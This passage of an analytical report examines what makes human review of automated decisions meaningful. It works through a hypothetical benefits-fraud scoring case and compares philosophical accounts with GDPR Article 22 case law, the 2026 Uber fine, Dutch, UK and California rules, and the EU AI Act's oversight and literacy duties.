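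- Evidence discipline and traceability means linking each claim to its source and marking anything that goes further. The dates of the moves could link to tenancy records. The word "organised" has no source, so the software should mark it as extrapolation.
- Procedural reflexivity, which Razeghi also calls limitation-signalling, means that someone or something criticises a specific claim and then repairs it. Noting that no document mentions an accomplice, and deleting "organised", would count. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes would not.
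- User appropriation means that the reader can dispute the output, change it and use it in her own reasoning. The caseworker might replace the conclusion with "recent separation, ask for the tenancy agreement" and record why.

The first five could all be true of a paragraph that nobody reads. Only the last concerns what the caseworker does. Razeghi would look for signs of it in the logs, including whether users make substantial changes. This could mislead, because a caseworker who checks a good paragraph thoroughly and rightly changes nothing would leave the same record as one who never looked. Baum and Laux handle this case better, since they recognise that good oversight can consist largely of watching and deliberately not intervening.

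Razeghi's argument is conceptual. It is plausible that a caseworker who sees "a marriage ending" beside "organised fraud" will ask the man before stopping his money, but the paper doesn't test whether caseworkers would do so or whether they would decide better overall.

### Whose account of the case counts

All six criteria could be met without anyone asking the man. In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers, and described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of their own experience, or can't get others to understand it, because shared concepts developed without people like them. Her best-known example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before there was a term for it.

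The benefits office could commit both. Suppose its records have a field for changes of address but none for the reason, and the old files used investigators' categories and left out claimants' explanations. The software and the staff then share the concept "unstable address history" but not "leaving a marriage." The man knows why he moved, but the records have no place for his explanation, so a caseworker could read everything on her screen carefully and never see it.

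Now suppose he telephones and explains. She isn't necessarily being unjust if she wants proof, because the flag is real evidence and people who commit fraud also offer explanations. But if she discounts what he says because she thinks people on benefits lie, that is testimonial injustice. The two cases can be hard for an outsider to tell apart, since a prejudiced caseworker can always cite the flag as her reason.

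Razeghi comes close to raising this concern. He tells readers to ask whose perspective an answer represents, and warns that if AI summaries repeatedly leave out minority voices, their concerns become less visible even when the formal record still contains them. He also wants users to be able to challenge the frame a system works within. But his examples of users are students, caseworkers and attorneys, and the man whose life the paragraph describes isn't a user of the software.

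The epistemic-injustice view mainly adds that the quality of an interpretation depends partly on whether the affected person's experience could have changed it. This doesn't mean that the person's account is true or that it should outweigh the documents.

### Better decisions, or someone to answer for them

These accounts also differ on why a person should be involved. Sterz and colleagues say human oversight shouldn't be an end in itself. On their view, the caseworker is there because she may prevent harm, and if she can't, there is little reason to keep her involved.

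Others think a person matters for reasons that don't depend on results. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* lists two such objections to autonomous weapons, that they make responsibility difficult to assign and that they fail to respect human dignity. Some critics whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite think it is wrong to let a machine control whether someone lives or dies, however good the machine becomes.

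The responsibility objection and the dignity objection lead to different arrangements. An office could suspend payments automatically and still have someone who answers for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Likewise, a director who understood the software and chose to let it stop payments would be responsible for the results. But she couldn't claim that anyone had considered this man's case. If he is owed that, someone has to read his file and be open to changing their mind because of it.

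The dignity objection arose over killing, and it is less clear that someone whose benefit is stopped is owed a human decision. Stopping a benefit is serious but usually reversible. Hardly anyone would feel insulted if software approved their claim, which suggests that any duty to involve a human applies mainly to decisions against people. A family that wrongly loses its rent money is also no better off if a human made the mistake.

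Defenders of the dignity view could reply that even a correct refusal should come with reasons that the man can examine and dispute. Razeghi similarly argues that the law's legitimacy depends partly on people being able to see and challenge the reasons for decisions. But software might one day supply good reasons, and defenders would then have to say what is still missing. If they answer that nobody has taken responsibility for those reasons, the dignity objection begins to resemble the responsibility objection again. To keep the two separate, they have to hold that being considered by another person is valuable in itself.

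The purpose of the review also affects what the reviewer needs. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those with a meaningful choice. It recommends that designers give overseers knowledge and real choices if the aim is to prevent ethically bad outcomes. These may matter less if the aim is only better performance. The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they were responsible.

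### A careful reviewer who makes things worse

Suppose the office now has a better tool that recommends either stopping or paying each flagged claim, and it is right in 90 of every 100 cases. A careful caseworker reads all 100 files and changes 12 recommendations. She corrects 4 mistakes but introduces 8, so accuracy falls to 86%.

Whether she has made things worse depends on which mistakes she made. Suppose the 4 corrections saved honest households from losing their payments, and the 8 new errors let fraudulent claims through. If $H$ is again the harm of cutting off an honest household and $F$ is the harm of paying a fraudulent claim, she has prevented $4H$ and caused $8F$. If $H$ is more than twice $F$, which many people would accept, she has done more good than harm, but an office that measured only accuracy would still remove her.

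If instead she has wrongly stopped 8 honest claims to catch 4 fraudulent ones, she has made things worse unless $F$ is more than twice $H$. Sterz and colleagues would probably say that she lacks epistemic access, however hard she works, because she can't tell when the tool is wrong. Tracking gives a less definite result. She responds to reasons but badly to the facts, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the acceptable level of reliability to be set for each purpose.

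Someone who thinks claimants are owed a human judgment could accept a few extra errors in exchange. But claimants suffer those errors, and the 8 households who lose their rent might well prefer the software. One way to reduce the conflict is to let the caseworker cancel suspensions but not add them. She would still review every suspension, and her mistakes could no longer cut off a family whose payments the tool would have continued, though they would still let some fraud through.

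### An inattentive reviewer who happens to be right

Her colleague approves 20 recommendations without opening a file, and all 20 turn out to be right. If the tool is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of this is about 12%. He was lucky. Even someone who cares only about results should object to how he works, because next month he will probably approve some mistakes.

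But if the tool is right 999 times in 1,000, there is about a 98% chance that all 20 recommendations are right, and the objection from results becomes very weak. He still fails the tracking test applied to his own judgment, because he would have approved a wrong recommendation just as readily. Baum and Laux would say that he is in the loop without being an overseer. Razeghi would say that he treated 20 candidate readings as settled. An attentive colleague who approved the same 20 files would have been ready to stop a bad one.

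The office as a whole might still pass both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests, if the software responds to the right facts and a director understands it and accepts responsibility. The suspensions would then be under meaningful human control, even though the inattentive caseworker contributed nothing to it. So an organisation can have control over its system even when the person who reads the outputs has no meaningful part in interpreting them. The office could remove his approval step without much loss if results and responsibility are all that matter. But if claimants are owed a human judgment, they haven't been getting one, and he needs to start reading the files.

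### Where the accounts agree and divide

The accounts emphasise different things, but they are compatible with four basic conditions for the caseworker's part to be meaningful:

- She can change the result, and the change takes effect.
- She knows enough about the output and the case to notice when the output is wrong or incomplete.
- She would have decided differently if the relevant facts had been different.
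- Someone identifiable understands how the decision came about and can answer for it.

They divide on these points:

- Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be a designer or an official far from the case. Razeghi wants an identified person to sign off each high-impact decision.
- Sterz and colleagues require good intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can be under meaningful control and serve bad ends.
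- Baum and Laux worry when a reviewer can no longer judge independently of the system. Razeghi expects readers and outputs to shape each other, and relies on visible sources and alternatives to keep the reader critical.
- The epistemic-injustice view requires that the affected person's own account be able to change the interpretation. The others leave this optional or mention it only in passing.
- Those who value human participation for its results would give it up if software alone did less harm. Those who think people are owed a human judgment would keep it at some cost in errors, but they haven't agreed how much.

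## Legal tests of whether a person really took the decision

Courts and data protection regulators have to decide whether or not a person took a decision, while philosophers can treat the person's part in it as more or less meaningful. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids software from taking important decisions alone, but it doesn't apply if a person takes the same decision with the software's help. Whether it applies to the benefits office's decisions therefore depends on whether the caseworker's click counts as taking a decision.

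### Article 22 step by step

The office would first have to ask whether there is a decision and whether it rests "solely" on automated processing. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The fraud score is an example of profiling.

It would then ask how the decision affects the man. Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on the British version of the article. It counts refusing someone a benefit as a legal effect, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a similarly significant one. A film recommendation is unlikely to qualify, but stopping the man's payment probably would, even for a short time.

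If the answer to both questions is yes, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The office could hardly rely on a contract, because it pays the man under a statute. His consent would mean little, since he needs the money for rent. In practice the office would need a law that authorises automated suspensions.

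An organisation that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must still, at least, let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive data, which benefits files often contain. Organisations must also tell people that they use such decisions and give meaningful information about the logic, though how far that entitles someone to an explanation of their own case is disputed.

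### How "solely" became a test of the review

European data protection regulators adopted guidelines against token human oversight in 2017 and revised them in 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) quotes their statement that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if the reviewer routinely applies the software's profiles without any real influence on the result.

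In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated drivers' fraud-risk scores, and profiles that influenced which trips they received, as automated decisions.

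The Uber ruling matters for evidence as well as for the definition. The court couldn't tell what Uber's reviewers had contributed, and this counted against Uber because the company knew how its staff worked and the drivers didn't. A benefits office that could show only a log of clicks would be in a similar position.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank took the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

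The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's last step counted as the decision. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, while the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

After *SCHUFA*, it is no longer enough to show that the caseworker pressed the button, because the red label may already have determined the outcome. But the ruling may not apply in exactly the same way here, because that case involved two organisations and the benefits office runs its own software. The court also didn't say how much a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it.

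The vagueness of "draws strongly" is a problem. Suppose two caseworkers each follow 95% of the labels. One checks the files and agrees because the labels are usually right, while the other never checks. If "draws strongly" meant only that the score and the decision usually match, even the most careful users of an accurate tool would look as if they weren't deciding anything. It seems better to ask whether the caseworker would have decided differently if the file had been different, which is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

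Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

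On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber, the same company as in the first Amsterdam ruling, €824,990,000. It announced the decision four days later. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions and the second largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023.

The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. The AP investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

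The new decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them, and temporarily deactivated accounts flagged for suspected fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives examples of what was flagged, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

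The AP found that Uber had taken fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the CNIL, the first finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The AP accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that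 its current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions.

Uber argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the systems suspended for suspected fraud. The AP hasn't published the total number of people affected.

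The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion here, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The published summary doesn't divide it between the two violations.

Uber has appealed. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October 2026 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says there is no final court decision yet. The amount could well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced. Separately, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action for compensation.

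The fine is a strong precedent against having no reviewer, but it gives little guidance on what a reviewer must do. The AP found that nobody had reviewed the decisions, so it didn't have to assess the quality of any review. If the appeal judges accept Uber's account of permanent deactivations, they will have to assess that quality, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023.

It is directly relevant to an office that puts its caseworker on the loop, because the man would lose his payment before anyone reviewed his case. Uber's argument that its suspensions were usually brief did not persuade the AP.

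### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The AP says much more about the quality of review in its guidance, published in July 2025 after a consultation that spring. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains that this matters to organisations because a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22.

The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* (2025) summarises the final version as a set of requirements. Reviewers need to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and to have enough knowledge of AI, a manageable workload and genuine authority to override the system. Organisations should train them and monitor figures such as how often they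 override it. Calling these requirements is too strong, because the AP presents the document as practical help. Its consultation draft says that it isn't a checklist and that the answer depends on the circumstances of each case.

The draft is most useful on what a person can add. An algorithm may treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or react to an empty address field when the person's address is protected. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment that day. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer is not free to consider facts like these.

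In the benefits office example, the court letter about the man's divorce has the same role as the dentist's appointment. If the caseworker may only confirm that he moved twice and changed his bank account, she can't take the letter into account, however long she spends on the file.

In the draft, the AP also recognises that a reviewer's authority can exist only on paper. It gives the example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells both its reviewers and the algorithm's designers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. In another example, a recruiter leaves an interview thinking that a candidate lacks leadership, but begins to doubt herself because an algorithm has scored the candidate 9. She can't express her impression as neatly as a score. The AP doesn't conclude that more discretion is always better, because reviewers have biases too and asking people for more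 information can burden them.

The AP's earlier advice on automated risk selection by government bodies, from October 2024, is even closer to the invented case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Tweede Kamer (2025), a written answer in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, applies the advice to the tax, benefits and customs agencies. These agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they use it only to judge whether they need to do something, such as make enquiries or gather information. Any consequences for the person must come only after meaningful human intervention. Other conditions apply, and the AP wants agencies to examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals afterwards.

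This fits the "look here first" reading of the red label. The office could use the label to choose which files the caseworker opens, and she could ask the man for papers. But the office couldn't automatically suspend his payment while he waited for her to read them. The DWP isn't subject to the Dutch advice, but its practice of holding a payment until staff have dealt with a referral would be hard to defend under that advice if the hold significantly affected claimants.

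### A proposal to rewrite the article

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. As PPC Land summarises it, the proposal would replace an individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may take automated decisions. It would also state that an organisation can decide by automated means even if a human could have taken the decision.

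At present, someone can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract because a member of staff could have made it. The proposal would rule out that argument, making the contract exception easier to use. But it would keep the word "solely", so courts would still have to judge whether a reviewer played a real part in the decision.

PPC Land says the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text of Article 22, which was still only a proposal in August 2026. This is plausible for the contract exception, but Uber would still have needed safeguards, and the finding that it didn't inform drivers properly is based on a different article.

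### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles use the phrase "no meaningful human involvement", so UK statute now includes a test that the EU has only in guidelines and case law.

The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) calls the British rules more permissive, because organisations can now rely on their own legitimate interests to justify an automated decision. They must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain a human review. Even so, the firm doubts that Uber's process would have been lawful in the UK. The law remains stricter about sensitive data, which would matter if the benefits office's software used medical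 records.

Parliament didn't define "meaningful", and the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 attempts to. It says that the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
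- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Checking a sample isn't enough, because nobody has reviewed the remaining decisions, and designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any individual case. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part and to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

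The last item on the list is weaker than it looks because it refers to the data behind the decision, whereas one question in the Dutch guidance is whether the reviewer can consider facts that the algorithm lacked. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though nothing in the example suggests that the manager asked why the employee was late. A caseworker who reread only the two addresses and the new bank account might satisfy the same wording, though she would mostly be reviewing evidence the software had already used.

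The ICO's review of recruitment, also from March 2026, is more demanding. It drew on talks with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The regulator concluded that many were probably taking solely automated decisions without realising it.

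In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every application, but she reads only the green ones and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one. The same manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in the decisions about some applicants and not others.

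The caseworker at the benefits office studies flagged claims and lets the rest through unread. The ICO's draft says that approving a benefit has a legal effect, as refusing one does, so those unread approvals may be automated decisions too. Claimants are unlikely to complain about being paid, but an office that wanted to stay outside the rules entirely would have to review the unflagged claims as well.

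The British position isn't settled. According to a law firm's note published on Mondaq in August 2026, the ICO had promised final guidance for that summer. It is unclear whether the ICO published it on time. Since May 2026 the ICO has also had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming, and according to the Mondaq note, it is not expected to take effect before 2027.

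### California

California's privacy regulator includes interpretation in its legal definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

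For human involvement, the official text requires that the person know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must also review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's first requirement, that the reviewer can interpret the system's output, is unusually direct. If she can't, there is no human involvement in the legal sense, even if she is diligent and free to disagree. The regulations don't say how a business should show that she can interpret it. The ICO's draft also expects reviewers to understand a system's outputs, but it is only guidance.

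The rules are also narrower than an earlier draft, which covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that the person used as a key factor. The regulator removed that part in 2025, so a business can now use such a score without triggering the rules if a person is involved in the way the definition requires.

The regulations cover businesses' decisions about things like loans, housing, jobs and health care, so they wouldn't apply to a public benefits office. But if a lender put the same red label on loan applications and its reviewer didn't meet the definition, the lender would have to notify applicants beforehand, answer their requests for information about the decision and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

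### The caseworker who approves every flag

Two hypothetical caseworkers both stop the payment on every flagged claim. One never opens the files. The other reads each file in full, but thinks the label means "this person cheated" and treats any contrary evidence as part of the deception. The table shows how California's rules would apply if they covered public offices, which they don't.

| Test | Never opens the file | Reads the file but misunderstands the label |
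|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | Solely automated | Doubtful, because she has authority but perhaps not competence |
| *SCHUFA* | The score is probably the decision | The score may still be the decision, because it settles how she reads everything else |
| Dutch guidance | Not meaningful | Probably not meaningful, because no other fact can change her mind |
| ICO draft | Solely automated | Probably solely automated, because she doesn't understand the output |
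| California | No human involvement | No human involvement, because she can't interpret the output |

The tests all give the same result for the caseworker who never opens a file. The result is less clear for her colleague, and California's test gives the clearest answer because it has a separate requirement about interpretation. A regulator would also find the colleague much harder to detect, because her log would show that she opened every attachment and her notes might be long.

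The share of flags a reviewer approves can help show whether the review was real. In the office described earlier, 490 of 670 flags were false alarms, so nobody who read the files properly would stop every payment. A reviewer who approved every flag there would give strong evidence that the review was not real. But if the software were nearly always right, a careful reviewer would also approve almost every flag. Organisations therefore need to know how often their software is wrong before they can learn much from the override rates they are told to monitor in the Dutch guidance.

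### What adding a reviewer achieves

All these rules divide decisions into human and automated ones and attach most of their duties to the automated ones. An organisation can therefore add a reviewer to avoid a prohibition in the EU, a set of safeguards in the UK, and the notice and opt-out requirements in California. The ICO openly presents this as a choice, telling employers either to involve a person meaningfully in each decision or to apply the safeguards.

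That choice is acceptable if the review is real. But real review is expensive, so the organisation has a reason to provide as little as a regulator will accept. At two minutes a file, the caseworker could get through 670 flags in about 22 hours. At fifteen minutes, which might be enough to read the attachments and telephone some of the claimants, she would need about 168 hours. She signs every file in both cases, and the organisation gets the same legal advantage if nobody examines the review more closely.

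The man could then end up worse off than if software had openly stopped his payment under a law that allowed it. In that case he would be entitled to the law's safeguards, which would normally include having a person look at the case. But if a court accepts a two-minute review as meaningful, Article 22 gives him no protection, because officially a person has already looked. He would keep his ordinary right to appeal against a benefits decision, and the AI Act's separate duty of human oversight might still apply to the software.

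## Legal duties to make AI outputs interpretable

The AI Act's duty of human oversight depends on what the software is for, not on whether a court would say that the caseworker really took the decision. The duty applies to uses that the Act lists as "high-risk", such as recruitment and migration control. The list probably covers the benefits office's fraud software too, because it includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits.

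The Act explicitly mentions interpretation for high-risk systems. Its duties fall on different parties and differ in strength, since a law can require someone to make a result possible, try to bring it about, or achieve it.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Whom it is meant to help | What it requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with clear instructions | Enable |
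| Article 14(4) | Provider | The deployer's overseers | A system they can understand, interpret, override and stop | Enable |
| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | People whom a biometric system identifies | No action until two people have confirmed the match | Achieve |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | People the system affects | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Achieve, but only for staffing |
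| Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Their staff | Measures that support AI literacy | Try |

None of these provisions requires anyone to make sure that the caseworker reads the red label correctly.

### What the provider has to explain

The provider's first duty is to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, an online copy of the law). The system must also come with instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, links several items in those instructions to techniques for explaining a system's output.

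The instructions for the fraud software should therefore explain what "82" measures, but the provider doesn't have all the information it needs to do this. In testing, it can measure how often the software flags fraudulent claims and how often it flags honest ones, but it doesn't know how common fraud is in each office that buys the software. As the earlier example showed, the same flag could mean a 27% chance of fraud in one office and an 82% chance in another.

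A single figure in the instructions would therefore mislead many buyers. The provider could instead print the two rates and show each office how to combine them with its own fraud rate, but the office would still need to know its fraud rate.

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They want it to require standard measures, though they accept that different fields may need different ones and that people should also judge the results. They define explainability as a system's ability to give reasons people can understand, and interpretability as how far experts can understand its outputs, given the complexity of its design. They quote a draft of Article 13, but the final text is no more precise on this point.

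Their definition of interpretability may focus too much on the model's design to meet the caseworker's needs. Suppose the software added 40 points for two moves and 42 for a new bank account. Anyone could follow the sum, but she still wouldn't know how many people with 82 points had cheated. She might learn that from the well-tested error rate of a far more complex model, even if nobody could explain how the model had reached the score. To interpret an output well, she'd want to know what produced it and how often outputs like it are right.

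### What "enable" means in Article 14

Article 13 refers to the deployer as an organisation, so a provider might try to comply by supplying a manual that only the purchasing department reads. Article 14 concerns the individuals who oversee the system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

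Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor how it runs, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly with whatever interpretation tools are available, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) supports judging the provider partly by how people actually read the output. Suppose nine out of ten trained caseworkers read "possible fraud, 82" as an 82% chance of fraud, although page 40 of the manual says otherwise. It would be odd to say that the software had enabled them to interpret it correctly. A provider could argue that supplying accurate information is enough, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives that argument some support. Courts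 haven't had to decide between these readings, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

It is also unclear how far an interpretation can be "correct". The caseworker is wrong if she thinks the score proves fraud. But whether a 27% chance of fraud justifies stopping the payment depends on how bad it is to leave an honest family without rent money, and the provider has no special knowledge of that. The Act's wording better fits deciding what the output indicates than deciding what to do about it.

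The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Knowing about a general tendency doesn't reliably help people notice it in their own decisions. The clinicians in the knee-scan study had been warned about over-reliance, but those interviewed afterwards still didn't realise that the AI had misled them.

Article 14(4) mentions only over-reliance, but in the skin disease study, dismissing good advice was the more serious mistake. A provider that warned users only about over-reliance might lead them to dismiss good advice more often. The duty to enable correct interpretation is broad enough to cover both mistakes, and it would be sensible to read it that way.

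### When two people have to agree

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a wrong match could do the most harm.

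This provision comes closest to requiring that someone interpret an output, because the check has to take place. How much it helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% of them if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the same blurred photographs mislead both people.

The word "separately" should at least stop the second person from simply countersigning the first person's conclusion. But both see the system's proposed match before they decide, so both may anchor on it. A second check also rejects more correct matches. If each person independently rejects 10% of them, together they will reject 19%. That may be acceptable when the alternative is detaining the wrong person, but applying the same rule to every benefits flag would be expensive.

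### What the deployer has to provide

According to Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers of these systems must take measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

The second duty requires the overseer to actually be competent, which makes it stronger than it looks. If the caseworker thinks the label means "this person cheated", the office can't fully defend itself by showing that it once sent her on a course. But the Act doesn't define how much competence is necessary, and a competent person can still misread a file.

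The duty to follow instructions could also affect how the caseworker interprets the output. If the provider wrote "open all attachments before acting on a label", the office would have to take measures to make sure its staff did so. But a provider has little commercial reason to write this, because it makes the software slower and more expensive to use. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the office decides how many files each caseworker handles.

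Article 4 covers more people because it applies to staff who use any AI system, high-risk or not. It has applied since February 2025. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces the original wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Even this wording required only an effort, but the effort had to aim for a sufficient level.

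### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, weakened this duty. Under the new article, providers and deployers have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

If an office's caseworkers all misunderstood the label after a training session, the office could have had trouble showing compliance under the old wording, but could cite the session as evidence under the new one. Lawmakers argued that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. This argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but weaker for an office that can stop people's rent money. The amendment applies equally to both, although Article 26 will eventually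 require more of the office.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The duties in those articles would have begun to apply to the Act's list of high-risk uses six days later. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

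Once a provider has sold the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the new duties apply to that model only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, the provider can keep selling new units of the unchanged model without the duties applying. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that isn't subject to Articles 13 and 14, provided the same model was on sale in November 2027.

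Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, the benefits office could keep using its current software, and a provider might hesitate to improve a confusing screen if the change could count as significant.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Articles 13 and 14 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the version in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can do this where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This could spare the manufacturer of a diagnostic tool from proving the same thing twice. But a medical device law that protects patients well in general might barely cover how a doctor interprets a score, so the effect on interpretation depends largely on how closely the Commission compares that law with Articles 13 and 14.

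### Missing standards and guidelines

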